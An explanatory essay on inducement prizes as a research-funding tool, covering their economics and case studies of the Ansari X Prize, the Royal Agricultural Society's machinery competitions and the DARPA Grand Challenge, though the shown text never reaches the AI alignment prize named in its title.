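# Prizes as a way to direct research: what they achieve, their side effects, and the design of an AI alignment prize

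## What an inducement prize is and how it differs from a grant

An inducement prize is a reward that a funder announces in advance and pays to whoever reaches a stated goal. The funder sets the goal and the prize money and leaves the method to the entrants. In 1919 the hotel owner Raymond Orteig offered $25,000 for the first nonstop flight between New York and Paris. Conventional wisdom held that such a flight would take a heavy plane with several engines and a large crew. Charles Lindbergh made the flight in 1927, alone, in a plane with one engine. A committee choosing among grant proposals would probably have backed the heavy plane. In *Prizes for Technological Innovation*, a paper urging the US government to offer more prizes, Kalil (2006) uses the flight to show the value of leaving the method open.

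Governments, companies and charities have offered inducement prizes for three centuries, from the longitude rewards of 1714 to the Ansari X Prize for private spaceflight. A recognition prize, such as a Nobel Prize, rewards past achievement and sets no goal beforehand. It may draw attention to a field, but a funder cannot use it to request a solution to a particular problem.

Funders pay for research because the market alone pays for too little of it. Rivals can often copy an idea cheaply once it exists, so the inventor collects only a small share of its value to everyone else. Kalil cites an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that innovators kept 2.2% of the total value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001. Patents, grants and prizes are all ways to make up some of the shortfall.

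### Push and pull funding

Economists distinguish push funding, such as a grant, which subsidises the inputs to research, from pull funding, such as a prize, which rewards the output. *Push or Pull?* (Rietzke, 2015) points out that a push funder may pay a researcher regardless of what she produces, whereas a pull funder gives her a strong reason to put in effort that nobody can observe.

Kalil's example of push funding going wrong is the X-33, a test vehicle for a reusable space launcher. NASA gave Lockheed Martin more than $900 million to build it, then cancelled the programme over problems with the fuel tanks, and no one expected the company to return the money. If NASA had offered a prize instead, the failure would have cost it almost nothing. But Lockheed Martin would have had to find the money itself, and might well have declined.

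The main drawback of pull funding is that entrants must already have the money to compete or be able to raise it, which most researchers and small companies find hard. Kalil notes that a prize for a breakthrough in high-energy physics would be useless if physicists first had to raise billions of dollars for a particle accelerator.

In practice, push funding (grants) and pull funding (prizes) overlap. The US National Institutes of Health pays researchers in advance and does not withhold the money if a project fails, but a researcher who delivers nothing will have trouble getting the next grant. Gallini and Scotchmer (2002), in *Intellectual Property*, conclude that a series of grants works much like a series of prizes, except that the researcher has to persuade the funder beforehand that the work might deserve a prize.

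### The main kinds of contest

Orteig's prize was a first-to-finish contest, in which the money goes to the first entrant to meet a fixed standard. In a best-by-deadline contest, the money goes to the best entry received by a set date. The equipment company Thermo Fisher Scientific hosted one in which software designers worked on ways for small healthcare providers in Mexico to share medical equipment, and one group of entrants competed for a single $15,000 prize for the highest-ranked design. According to Challenge Works, a British organisation that designs and runs prizes, first-to-finish contests favour speed, while best-by-deadline contests favour quality and novelty but are harder to judge. A first-to-finish contest also needs an exact standard from the start, and may stay open for decades if nobody meets it. A best-by-deadline contest can use vaguer criteria, but it ends at the deadline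 even if every entry is poor.

Either format can include milestone payments, which are smaller sums for defined steps towards the goal. The film rental company Netflix offered $1 million for a better way of predicting its customers' tastes, and also paid $50,000 a year to the team that had most improved on the previous year's best result.

An advance market commitment is a promise to buy a set quantity of a future product at a set price if it meets a specification. In the vaccine example in Williams's *Innovation inducement prizes*, a poor country pays, say, $1 per treatment and the sponsors add $15, up to a maximum number of purchases. In exchange, the developer agrees to cap the long-run price or to license the technology to other manufacturers. In June 2009, a group of governments and the Gates Foundation committed $1.5 billion on such terms for a vaccine against pneumococcal disease,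 and four suppliers made offers. Unlike with the usual lump-sum prize, the sponsors pay only if somebody buys the product.

### When a team enters

Whether a prize attracts anyone comes down to a sum that each possible entrant has to do, at least roughly. Let P be the purse, p the team's chance of winning it, B the value of everything else the team expects from taking part (publicity, learning, later sales) and C the cost of competing. The team enters when

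p × P + B > C.

Suppose ten equally good teams compete for a $10 million prize, and one of them is sure to win. Each has a one-in-ten chance, so the prize is worth $1 million to each team. If competing costs a team $3 million and brings other benefits worth $2.5 million, the team enters, because the prize and the other benefits are together worth $3.5 million. Without the other benefits, the prize would have to exceed $30 million for the team to enter.

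The example also shows how entrants can spend far more than the purse without anyone being foolish. Ten teams spending $3 million each have spent $30 million in pursuit of $10 million. The ratio of total spending to the purse is the prize's leverage, here three. As more teams join, each one's chance falls, and at twenty teams the left side has dropped to exactly $3 million and there is no longer any gain from joining. By then the leverage is six. (This assumes that the publicity does not thin out as the field grows, which it probably does.)

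Brennan, Macauley and Whitefoot (2011), in *Prizes or Patents for Technology Procurement*, work out a version of this condition with two things the simple one leaves out: risk, and the other work the team could be doing. Their innovator has no rivals and is certain of the purse on delivery. She goes for the prize when

P − C − Kσ² > V,

where C is now the expected cost, σ² the variance of that cost, K a measure of how much she dislikes uncertainty and V the net return on her best alternative project. In the ten-team example each entrant was ahead by $0.5 million. If another client were offering work that would clear $0.6 million, the team would stay away.

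A prize can therefore be smaller than the revenue an inventor would expect from selling the same invention, because the inventor no longer bears the risk that it won't sell. An exception can arise when revenue and cost tend to rise and fall together. Uncertain revenue then partly offsets uncertain cost, and a fixed prize removes that offset. Brennan and colleagues find that a prize leaves the inventor with more risk than selling the invention would if the correlation between revenue and cost exceeds half the ratio of revenue's standard deviation to cost's.

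### Patents, prizes and research contracts

A funder can use the entry condition to judge whether a prize will draw entrants, but not whether a prize is the right instrument. *The Economics of Invention Incentives* (Wright, 1983) is the standard treatment of that second question. It compares patents, prizes and research contracts, and finds that any of the three can be best, depending on what the funder and the researcher each know about the cost of the work and the value of the result.

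In the simplest case, the funder and the inventor both know a project's cost and value, and patents are a worse way to fund it than prizes or contracts. A patent gives the inventor a temporary monopoly, and the inventor recovers the cost of the research by charging more than the product costs to make. Some people who would have paid the production cost go without, a waste that economists call deadweight loss. Funding a prize or contract through taxes also causes deadweight loss, but Gallini and Scotchmer explain that this loss is usually smaller because monopoly pricing amounts to a heavy tax on the buyers of one product, whereas general taxation spreads the burden widely. A funder who knows the costs and values can choose the projects with the largest net benefit and pay on delivery.

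A prize can waste money when only the researchers know what a project would cost and what it would be worth, and the funder must fix the terms before finding out. Suppose a health ministry believes a new diagnostic test is worth $50 million when it is worth $5 million. If the ministry sets a prize based on that belief, companies may rationally spend $40 million developing the test. If they could expect only a patent, the same companies would look at the likely sales and drop the idea. This screening is the main advantage of patents in Wright's comparison. The funder does not need to know which projects are worthwhile, because firms that choose badly lose their own money.

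According to Challenge Works' summary of the paper, contracts are best for incremental work with a high chance of success. When the cost of the research is uncertain, prizes and patents do better than contracts. Prizes do best on problems between the routine and the wildly speculative, where few people can do the research or the funder does not know how many can. Too large a purse leads to waste, as rival teams repeat one another's work and keep their intermediate findings to themselves.

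Gallini and Scotchmer add a problem that patents, prizes and simple auctions for the contract all fail to solve. Suppose two firms are considering the same vaccine. One could develop it cheaply but has information suggesting that demand will be low. The other has good reason to expect high demand, but its costs are too high. If they shared what they know, the first firm would go ahead. Otherwise, both may stay out. Even when the funder knows the vaccine's value but not the firms' costs, the best scheme tends to be a mixture of fixed fees and prizes tailored to each firm. A plain prize is ideal in one simple case, when only one firm is qualified and the prize equals the invention's value to society.

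### A clear goal and an unknown path

Kalil's rule of thumb is that prizes suit cases where the funder can define the goal in concrete terms but the means of reaching it are too speculative for an ordinary research programme or purchase. If the means were known, the funder could hire someone to carry them out. Without a clear goal, the funder could not tell who had won or assure entrants beforehand that they would be paid. Brennan and colleagues similarly conclude from their model that prizes tend to be better when the buyer knows its needs but not the technology, and patents when it knows neither.

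Some evidence supports the "unknown path" half. Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani (2011), whose study Challenge Works summarises, analysed 9,661 software contests. Adding competitors lowered the average entrant's performance, since each had less chance of winning, but raised the odds that somebody would find an exceptional solution. The benefit outweighed the harm on problems that drew on several fields of knowledge, but on simpler problems extra entrants made the results worse.

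The need for a clear goal explains the wide agreement that prizes are a poor way to pay for basic research, where the best discoveries are often ones nobody thought to ask for. Williams adds that grants probably encourage researchers to publish early results, while prize entrants may keep theirs secret. Mathematics is a partial exception, because a theorem can be both fundamental and easy to specify. For example, the Wolfskehl Prize for a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem left little room for argument about what counted as winning.

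The rule is sensible but less strict than Wright's analysis. Wright's case for prizes depends on the funder knowing the value of the result, and a funder can know exactly what it wants without knowing what to pay for it. Kalil also recommends prizes for highly speculative work, while Wright's strongest case for prizes does not extend to such work.

Burstein and Murray (2016) make a broader complaint in *Innovation Prizes in Practice and Theory*. They find no satisfying justification for prizes in the economic literature or in the policy literature that led Congress to promote them, and no account in either of how prizes actually run. They observe that economists have modelled a prize as payment to an inventor for giving the invention to the public, which makes it a substitute for a patent. Real funders offer a set sum for the solution to a known problem, and the winner generally keeps the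 patent. Of 21 prizes whose terms Brennan and colleagues collected, 17 left the intellectual property with the winner, although 14 of those required a licence.

Galasso, Mitchell and Virag (2018) have since supplied part of the missing justification. They argue, again in Challenge Works' summary, that prize rules can specify only some of what makes an invention good. The cash pays for the measurable part, such as a car's fuel efficiency, and the patent gives the winner a reason to care about the rest, including whether anyone would want to drive the car. This helps with consumer products, but less so where the winning entry has no market.

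### The growth of prizes and the evidence for them

Prizes fell out of favour in the early twentieth century as patents and research grants took over, and they returned in its last decades. Williams cites a 2009 estimate by the consulting firm McKinsey that the prize sector was worth $1 billion to $2 billion, more than fifteen times its value in 1970. That was still small compared with the $55 billion American universities spent on research in 2009. Among the prizes of $100,000 or more that McKinsey examined, inducement prizes made up about 3% of the money before 1991 and 78% from 1991 to 2007. The America COMPETES Reauthorization Act of 2010 gave every US federal agency broad authority to offer them.

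Research on whether prizes work has not kept pace. When someone wins, it is hard to know whether the invention would have come along without the prize, perhaps a year later. Williams wrote in 2012 that the evidence base was very small and called for field experiments. In July 2026 Challenge Works reported that the literature still relies heavily on historical case studies, and that few studies make a convincing comparison with what would have happened without the prize. Those few point to positive effects on intermediate outcomes.

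Challenge Works is in the business of running prizes and has delivered more than a hundred in the past decade, so its enthusiasm for them should be given less weight. In the same document, it introduces prizes as "a proven tool to spur innovation" but concedes a few pages later that robust evidence of their effectiveness is lacking. The concession is more believable because it goes against the organisation's interest.

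A funder considering a prize needs to judge how many people and how much money it will attract, and whether they will stay with the subject after the contest. It also needs to consider what other work the entrants will give up, and whether the winner will be what it wanted. The funder's purpose is what it hopes to gain from the prize, but the rules can state only a target, a condition that judges can measure, and an entry can meet the target without serving the purpose. In 1992 a group of American electricity companies offered $30 million for an energy-efficient refrigerator. Whirlpool won on the technical specifications the following year, but most of the money depended on selling 250,000 of the refrigerators by 1997. Customers found them too expensive, sales fell short, and Whirlpool never collected the prize.

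## How much effort a prize attracts: the Ansari X Prize

In 1996 the X Prize Foundation, an American non-profit run by the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis, offered $10 million to the first private team to send a reusable crewed craft into space twice within two weeks. By the time a team won in 2004, the entrants had together spent several times the prize money. The contest, later named the Ansari X Prize, has become the standard example of a prize that attracted far more effort than its funder paid for.

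Orteig's prize inspired the foundation, which put great effort into publicity. About 20 astronauts, including Buzz Aldrin, came to the announcement in St. Louis, and the head of NASA endorsed the contest (Luciano Kay, *Managing Innovation Prizes in Government*, 2011). The foundation did not yet have the $10 million. It eventually insured the prize, much as a golf club insures its prize for a hole in one. The insurer would pay if a team won by the end of 2004, and the foundation owed only the premiums. The Ansari family of Dallas, who had made their money in telecommunications, helped pay for this and gave the prize its name.

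To win, a craft had to reach 100 km, a common definition of the edge of space. It had to carry a pilot and have the room and lifting power for two passengers, because the foundation hoped the winning design would lead to space tourism. At least 90% of a team's money had to come from private sources. Teams could otherwise use any technology they liked.

Twenty-six teams from seven countries registered. According to Kay, three carried out some kind of test flight, two scheduled an attempt on the prize and one made an attempt. Scaled Composites, the team that made the attempt, was an aircraft design company in Mojave, California, led by Burt Rutan and backed by Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen. Its carrier aircraft took a small rocket plane, SpaceShipOne, to about 15 km and released it. The pilot then fired the rocket and coasted above 100 km. For the descent, the rear of the wings pivoted upwards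 to slow and stabilise the craft, then folded flat so that the pilot could glide to a runway. SpaceShipOne made its two qualifying flights on 29 September and 4 October 2004.

### Who entered, and why

Kay, then a doctoral researcher at the Georgia Institute of Technology, studied the prize after it had ended, using questionnaires, interviews and documents. He classed 18 of the 26 teams as unconventional, meaning they came from outside the industry. The foundation had wanted such teams. One of its managers told Kay that it had set the purse high enough to interest enthusiasts but too low to attract the big aerospace companies.

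The purse alone could not have justified Scaled Composites' spending under the entry condition, since the company spent about $30 million to win $10 million. Kay found that entrants cared about reputation, publicity, learning and the possible market for their technology, and that for many of them these mattered more than the money. He still thought the money was important, because a large purse attracted the media attention that many of the other benefits depended on.

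Teams also had to raise their own money, which Kay's report to the US National Science Foundation describes as a constraint on their technical work. An amateur group with a promising design might never have got beyond drawings.

Kay compared the contest with the Northrop Grumman Lunar Lander Challenge, which NASA and the defence company sponsored from 2006 to 2009. Teams had to build a rocket-powered vehicle that could take off and land vertically, imitating a flight on the Moon. The $2 million purse was split into first and second prizes at two levels of difficulty. Nobody won in 2006 or 2007, so NASA carried the money over. Two start-ups, Armadillo Aerospace and Masten Space Systems, won the whole purse between them in 2008 and 2009.

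Twelve small American teams took part, and most built and flew something. They spent an estimated $20 million and 100,000 hours. Several entrants came from software, including Armadillo's founder, John Carmack, who was best known for programming the video game *Doom*. They worked as they had in software, and Kay credits such outsiders with simpler and cheaper designs. By one estimate that Kay cites, the technology cost a third as much as similar work for the Delta Clipper, an experimental rocket of the 1990s. NASA later paid Armadillo and Masten $475,000 for test flights of their vehicles.

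Kay concluded that the Ansari prize sped up work already under way, whereas the Lunar Lander Challenge started work in a narrow field where nobody had been active. This is somewhat at odds with his other conclusion that prizes induce more innovation when the rules are open-ended and the gap in technology is large. The Ansari prize had the more open rules and the larger gap, yet the Lunar Lander Challenge appears to have done more to start new work. The two contests also differed in size, sponsor, date and format, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of the rules. Kay also had no comparison group of similar engineers who were not offered a prize. His judgement of what would have happened without the prizes depends largely on the accounts of people who took part in the contests or knew the industry.

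### Why the spending estimates differ

Entrants to the Lunar Lander Challenge spent about ten times the purse, a leverage of ten. Published estimates for the Ansari prize vary widely. Scientific American quotes a little over $60 million, which would make the leverage about six. The most common figure is more than $100 million, or a leverage of ten. Kay took it from the X Prize Foundation, which had an obvious interest in a high number, and many later writers have repeated it. Schroeder, who wrote a master's thesis on inducement prizes at the Colorado School of Mines, put the spending at $400 million, or 40 times the purse.

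A rough check is to subtract the $30 million that Scaled Composites spent and divide the rest among the other 25 teams.

| Estimated total | Leverage | Left for the 25 losing teams | Average per losing team |
|---|---|---|---|
| $60 million | 6 | $30 million | $1.2 million |
| $100 million | 10 | $70 million | $2.8 million |
| $400 million | 40 | $370 million | $14.8 million |

The bottom row is hard to believe as a count of money spent on the contest. The average losing team would have to have spent half as much as the winner, but only two losing teams ever test-flew anything. The other rows are more plausible, though a few well-funded teams probably spent much of the total.

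Much of the disagreement may come from what each estimate includes. Kay calls leverage a fuzzy quantity and lists several things an evaluator might count: cash spent on research, donated equipment, hours worked, activity by organisations that never registered, and investment that entrants attracted after the contest. An hour of a volunteer's time adds nothing if the evaluator counts only cash, and perhaps $50 if she prices it as an engineer's. Including later investment makes an even bigger difference. Scaled Composites later signed a $250 million contract with the space tourism company Virgin Galactic, which alone would add 25 to the leverage.

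Estimates can also be too low. In Route Fifty's *Want to Solve Society's Most Urgent Problems?* (2020), Kay points out that evaluators sometimes miss volunteers, part-time participants and indirect investment. All of these leverage figures also include any spending that would have happened without the prize, such as $2 million that a team would have spent on rockets anyway. To measure what a prize adds, an evaluator would have to subtract that spending, which nobody has done for the Ansari prize.

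### Is high leverage a good sign?

Diamandis presents leverage as one of the main attractions of prizes. In a paper promoting them, he writes that a well-structured prize draws 10 to 40 times its purse and that the funder pays only the winner. This is an advantage for a funder with a fixed budget. The X Prize Foundation could not have bought $100 million of rocket research, or even $60 million.

Douglas Holtz-Eakin, then director of the Congressional Budget Office, told a House subcommittee in 2004 that prizes don't change the underlying risks and rewards, and that researchers still have to be paid. He concluded that a prize for something risky and expensive would have to be very large. The Ansari prize suggests that he underestimated how much people will pay for publicity or for the fun of building a spaceship. But he was right that someone else has to pay the costs the funder avoids.

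Leverage measures cost, so a high figure is little evidence of efficiency. Suppose two contests each produce the same spacecraft for a $10 million purse, but entrants spend $60 million in one and $400 million in the other. The second contest has higher leverage, but it leaves society $340 million worse off than the first unless the extra spending produces something else of value. Some of it may just pay for rival teams to repeat one another's work.

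How much of the losing teams' spending counts as a loss depends on why they spent it and what they kept. A sponsor who wanted publicity may have got it. A student who worked on a rocket for two years learned engineering, and Armadillo, which didn't win the Ansari contest, went on to compete in the Lunar Lander Challenge. Many teams planned to build spaceflight businesses whatever the result, according to *X PRIZE Foundation*, a Stanford Graduate School of Business teaching case on the contest. The clearest losses fell on teams that misjudged their chances, or whose backers expected a business that never came. The leverage figure includes all of this spending, whether or not it was a loss.

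The same ratio may also not hold for other prizes. Some experts whom Kay cites recommend a purse of a quarter to a third of the expected cost of winning, which assumes that entrants will have other reasons to pay the rest. In spaceflight, those reasons were fame and a possible tourist market. A workshop report from the National Academies Press warns that the further a goal lies from any market, the larger the purse must be to attract contestants. A purse of a third of the cost might therefore attract nobody to an obscure problem with no customers.

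### What the prize added

The prize money alone does not explain why SpaceShipOne was built. Rutan had been sketching ideas for a crewed spacecraft since the mid-1990s, but full development began only in 2001, when Allen agreed to pay for it. For nearly five years, the offer of $10 million was not enough to get the eventual winner building. The purse also can't have been Allen's main reason for funding the project, since it would cover only a third of the cost even if everything went well.

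The prize probably affected the timing and the design. The insurance ran out at the end of 2004, which gave Rutan's team a firm deadline, and the team won with less than three months to spare. The rules also required room for three people and a second flight within two weeks, neither of which a rich enthusiast would have needed just to see a private craft reach space. Kay's description of the prize as an accelerator therefore seems right. Without the prize, Rutan and Allen might well have built a spaceplane anyway, perhaps a few years later or with a single seat.

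Amateur teams with no background in aerospace would have had little reason to start on a spacecraft in the late 1990s without the prize and the attention that came with it. The case that the prize caused the work is therefore stronger for these teams, which mostly never flew, than for the one team that succeeded. A funder who wants a wide search for ideas may still value the amateurs' work, but one who only wants the spacecraft should credit the prize with little more than bringing it forward by some years.

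### The market that was supposed to follow

SpaceShipOne never flew again after winning, and it now hangs in the Smithsonian's National Air and Space Museum. The foundation had wanted to show that private spaceflight was possible, change people's minds about what private companies could do, and create business opportunities.

The business opportunity seemed to come immediately. On 27 September 2004, two days before the first qualifying flight, Richard Branson announced that his new company, Virgin Galactic, would license the technology from Allen and Rutan and carry tourists, starting in about 2007. Scaled Composites began work on a larger craft, SpaceShipTwo. Behar (2012) describes SpaceShipTwo and its carrier aircraft as offspring of the prize.

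Progress was slow, and there were two fatal accidents. An explosion during a ground test killed three Scaled Composites employees in 2007, and a SpaceShipTwo broke up in flight in 2014, killing the co-pilot. Virgin Galactic flew its first commercial mission in June 2023, about sixteen years late. It flew six more in the following year, then retired the craft to build successors, which it planned to start flying with passengers in late 2026. Its main rival, Jeff Bezos's company Blue Origin, began taking passengers on short trips to space in 2021 with its own rocket. In January 2026 it suspended those flights for at least two years to concentrate on the Moon.

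Two decades after the prize, suborbital tourism is a small and intermittent business. Aerospace America credits the prize with jump-starting a commercial space industry that accounts for about $60 billion of economic activity in the United States. This is hard to accept, because most of the industry's money comes from satellites and from orbital launches, which take far more energy than a brief flight above 100 km. SpaceX, the most important of the new launch companies, started in 2002, did not enter the contest and grew with the help of large NASA contracts. The prize may have made investors and regulators take private spaceflight more seriously, and the US government did issue its first licence for a crewed suborbital rocket flight to Scaled Composites. Such an effect could be valuable, but nobody has measured it.

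The X Prize Foundation clearly benefited. Diamandis considered closing it after 2004 but instead turned it into an institute for running prizes in other fields, including medicine and energy. The fame of the Ansari prize helped him find sponsors.

### Medals and cash at the English agricultural shows

We can't observe what would have happened in the 1990s without the Ansari prize. But when many prizes are offered in some years and fields and not in others, researchers can compare outcomes with and without them. *Inducement Prizes and Innovation* (Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas, 2011) makes this comparison using the records of the Royal Agricultural Society of England, which held competitions for farm machinery at its annual shows. The society made 1,986 awards from 15,032 entries between 1839 and 1939.

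The society published a list of prizes a year before each show and then tested the entries rigorously. Judges ran reaping machines on working farms, and at ploughing trials they used an instrument that measured how hard the horses had to pull. If no entry was good enough, they gave no award. In 1877 they withheld the gold medal for sheaf-binding machines, then gave it the next year to an improved model from the American manufacturer McCormick.

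Brunt and colleagues sorted the machinery into twelve categories and asked whether a category saw more patents in years when the society offered prizes for it. In simplified form, their model was

log(expected patents) = a × log(cash offered) + b × medals offered + adjustments,

where the adjustments allow for differences between categories and years and for each category's long-run trend. Their best-known estimate of b is 0.077. Since e^0.077 is about 1.08, one more medal went with about 8% more patents. The effect of cash was much smaller, with a doubling of the money going with less than 1% more patents.

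The 8% figure comes from only 17 of the hundred years, 1856 to 1872, when the society rotated its prizes among three groups of machinery on a fixed three-year cycle. A society that is free to choose will tend to offer prizes in fields where inventors are already busy, and the prizes will then appear to cause work that would have happened anyway. Because the rotation was fixed in 1855, the society could not choose fields in response to what inventors were working on later.

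This is a good reason to prefer the rotation years, but the results from the other years are a problem. Over the whole century, Brunt and colleagues found no statistically significant effect of medals or cash on patents. The bias they worried about would make prizes look more effective outside the rotation years, but prizes look less effective in those years. They suggest that the rotation gave inventors more time to prepare, and that prizes may have mattered less once news travelled faster. Either could be true. Even within the rotation years, the overall effect of medals is no longer statistically significant once the model also accounts for cash, although the effect of gold medals on total patents remains significant. The society offered only 16 gold medals in the whole century, so any estimate of their effect depends on very few cases.

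The evidence on entry is firmer. Doubling the number of cash prizes while keeping their average value the same brought in about 23% more entrants. Raising the average value while keeping the number the same brought in slightly fewer. Inventors seem to have wanted an award more than the money, understandably, since the typical cash prize was worth about a third of the price of a single machine and a manufacturer could advertise a win for years.

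Brunt and colleagues conclude that medals did more for innovation than cash, and suggest that today's funders could save money by relying on prestige. Their estimates do not quite show that medals work better, because they compare adding one medal with doubling small cash sums. Neither is much like offering $10 million to someone who must first raise $30 million. The medals were also commercially valuable because a respected society had tested the machines and farmers were waiting to buy them. A new funder with no reputation, or one working in a field without customers, could not offer a medal worth as much.

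Patents are an imperfect measure of invention, since inventors patented only 17% of the losing entries at the shows and 22% of the winning ones. If prizes encouraged unpatented inventions too, the study understates their effect. To separate valuable patents from trivial ones, the study also counted those whose owners later paid a £50 fee to keep them in force. In the rotation years, one more medal was associated with about 18% more of these patents, but this result also loses its statistical significance once the model accounts for cash prizes.

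Patents can also increase without any increase in invention. An inventor about to exhibit a machine in public has a new reason to protect it from copying. She might also hold back a plough she finished in 1857 until the rotation returned to ploughs, which would move a patent from one year to another and make the prize appear to have increased invention. Brunt and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities. They checked whether inventors moved between categories to follow the prizes and found no sign of it. Patents in the prize categories also rose among inventors who never entered the shows, which they take as evidence that everyone learned from the society's list where improvement was needed.

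Inventors at the shows could hold a patent and win a prize for the same machine. The Royal Society of Arts, an older body that gave prizes for many kinds of inventions, at first refused to reward anything patented. *Prestige and Profit*, a study of several thousand of its prizes between 1750 and 1850, finds that inventors with something valuable to sell usually patented it and ignored the society. The X Prize Foundation avoided that problem by letting teams keep the rights to their designs, so Allen and Rutan could collect the $10 million and still license their spacecraft to Branson.

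## Whether researchers change direction, and for how long

The spending figures for the Ansari X Prize count both Burt Rutan's team and the amateurs as effort the prize attracted, but only the amateurs clearly took up work that was new to them.

Redirection is the change a prize causes in what researchers work on. It takes three forms. New people may enter the field, from other occupations or at the start of their careers. Established researchers may switch to the prize topic from another. People already working on the topic may speed up, so that a result arrives in, for example, 2005 instead of 2009. Speeding up may be enough for a funder who only wants the result, but one who wants the field to keep producing results after the contest needs people to join and stay.

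A count of papers or patents can't separate three possible effects of a prize. Suppose a topic produces 100 papers a year before a prize and 140 a year afterwards. The extra 40 could come from students writing their first papers, from established researchers who used to write about something else, or from researchers already working on the topic who finished their work early.

To tell the effects apart, a researcher would need each person's publication record for several years before and after the announcement. A newcomer has no earlier papers in the field. Someone who switched has earlier papers on other topics, and publishes fewer of those as they publish more on the prize topic. If work has only sped up, the same people publish throughout, and a rise in papers is followed by a shortfall, because papers brought forward from 2008 to 2006 are missing in 2008. The records must also cover similar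 people whom the prize did not reach, since some researchers would have moved to the prize topic anyway.

### The DARPA Grand Challenge

In 2001 the US Congress called for a third of the military's ground combat vehicles to be autonomous by 2015. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research agency, took on the job. It normally pays contractors and universities to do research, but this time it announced a race, with $1 million for a vehicle that could drive itself across 142 miles of the Mojave Desert in under ten hours.

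*DARPA Grand Challenge*, an article on DARPA's first race, reports that more than 100 teams applied. Fifteen vehicles started on 13 March 2004. Carnegie Mellon University's Sandstorm went the farthest, stopping after a little more than seven miles. DARPA awarded no prize, doubled the purse and scheduled a second race for October 2005.

The second race drew 195 teams from 36 states and four countries. DARPA's trials cut the field to 43 teams and then to 23, which set off on a new course of 132 miles. All but one of the 23 went further than the best vehicle of 2004. Five finished, four of them within ten hours. Stanford University's Stanley, a modified Volkswagen, won the $2 million prize, and Sandstorm came second. *Robots in the Desert*, by David Patterson, then president of the Association for Computing Machinery, describes the result in *Communications of the ACM*.

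Ingenia's *The Grand Challenge* explains that engineers already had the key components of an autonomous vehicle but still had to combine them into one reliable system. In 1995 two Carnegie Mellon researchers had crossed the United States in a minivan that steered itself for about 98% of the way, while they worked the accelerator and brakes. So a good part of the improvement between 2004 and 2005 came from speeding up existing work. *Tournaments with a Standard* (2024) quotes DARPA's stated purpose, which was "to accelerate the development of autonomous vehicle technologies" for military use. The agency's director, Anthony Tether, said in Scientific American's *Innovations from a Robot Rally* that he did not expect a robot ready for mass production.

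The race also brought in people from outside robotics. Tweney's *Eyes on the Prize* lists inventors, entrepreneurs and high-school students among those the race stimulated. A team from a California high school reached the starting line in 2004, but its car hit a wall there. The Gray Insurance Company of Louisiana, which had no history in robotics, entered a Ford in 2005 and was the only non-university entrant to finish within the time limit.

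Sebastian Thrun, who led the winning Stanford team, was already a prominent roboticist and the director of Stanford's artificial intelligence laboratory. He had built robots that guided visitors around museums. A car that could drive itself across the desert was a new project for him, but it used much of what he already knew about interpreting noisy sensor readings. Whether he switched topic depends on how broadly one defines a topic, which makes redirection hard to measure.

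### Where the entrants went

Several entrants never went back to their old work. David Hall ran a loudspeaker company called Velodyne. He entered DARPA's first two driverless-vehicle races with his brother, found the available sensors inadequate and built a spinning laser scanner that measured distances in every direction. In 2007 DARPA held a third race, the Urban Challenge, where vehicles had to handle traffic and junctions. Five of the six finishers carried Hall's scanner, and Velodyne became a leading supplier to the driverless-car industry.

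Google started a driverless-car project in 2009 under Thrun. Its early members included Chris Urmson, from the Carnegie Mellon teams, and Anthony Levandowski, who had entered a self-balancing motorcycle in the desert races. The project later became Waymo. Other entrants stayed with military work. Ten years after the first race, DARPA (2014) reported that Oshkosh Defense, whose truck had finished the 2005 course outside the time limit, had developed an unmanned vehicle for the Marine Corps. TORC Robotics, a finisher in 2007, was also working on vehicles for the Marines.

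This is better evidence of lasting redirection than any from the Ansari prize, but it comes from the people who did well. About 190 of the 195 teams of 2005 never finished the course, and many of their members presumably went back to their old jobs. Those who stayed also had new sources of money. DARPA offered another $2 million first prize in 2007, and Google and the carmakers later spent far more. Without that money, the desert races might have produced some good engineers and a few vehicles but little lasting change in what people worked on.

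### The research the contest drew on

Patterson thought the race reflected badly on DARPA's funding policy. University teams took the first three places and made up 40% to 50% of the finalists, depending on whether one counts joint teams with industry, and a slightly smaller share of the 43 semifinalists. Their vehicles relied on advances in machine learning and computer vision from academic research. Patterson called FastSLAM, which Thrun helped to develop in 2002, critical to Stanley's success. A robot uses this method to map its surroundings while working out its own position on the map.

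Patterson wrote in Communications of the ACM that, in the same period, DARPA had moved towards classified research and projects with short deadlines for deciding whether to continue, both of which discourage universities from taking part. DARPA's funding of contracts led by academics had fallen by half. Its budget for university computer science dropped from $214 million to $123 million, a cut more than forty times the 2005 prize.

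Patterson represented a profession that wanted its funding restored, and one race cannot show how much harm the cuts did. A company that hired the same researchers might have done equally well. But the timing supports his main point. Eighteen months is enough to fix a vehicle's software and test it in the desert, but hardly enough to invent the methods the software uses. The prize showed what twenty years of push funding had made possible. A funder who copied the race in a field without that history could expect a result closer to that of the 2004 race, which no vehicle finished.

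The race may still have done something the grants had not, which was to show outsiders how close driverless vehicles were to working. Before 2004 they had no easy way to know whether the technology was nearly ready or decades away. The first public test on a fixed course suggested that it was far from working, and the second, a year and a half later, suggested that it was close. Jan Walker, a DARPA spokesman, told Tweney that the prize approach was particularly useful for "energizing a community". Tracing which methods came from which grant would not reveal such an effect.

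### Did the professors who entered change?

In a 2021 doctoral dissertation, the economist Sigurdson compared university researchers who took part in the 2005 race with matched controls who did not. The data tracked the publications of more than 1,600 scientists before and after the contest. Sigurdson used difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change among the controls from the change among participants over the same years. For example, if participants gained seven co-authors a year and the controls gained three, the estimated effect of the contest would be four co-authors a year.

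Sigurdson found that in the ten years after the race, participants had 31% more distinct co-authors a year than expected from the comparison. They also published more often with people from other disciplines. Most of the new collaborators were not from rival teams, so the contest does not seem to have worked simply by introducing entrants to one another. The effects were strongest at the more prestigious universities.

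Some of the extra collaboration is probably due to participants writing more papers, since people who write more papers usually work with more people. Participants published about two more papers a year than the control group, which published about five. That increase of about 40% is larger than the increase in co-authors.

Ambitious professors with growing laboratories may also have been more likely to enter a robot race, and might have gained more collaborators without it. Sigurdson limited the controls to researchers who had not entered but whose earlier records suggested they were likely to, and in a separate test removed the members of the most successful teams. The main result held, though its size and statistical significance varied. Neither test can rule out a difference in ambition that had not yet shown up in the researchers' publications.

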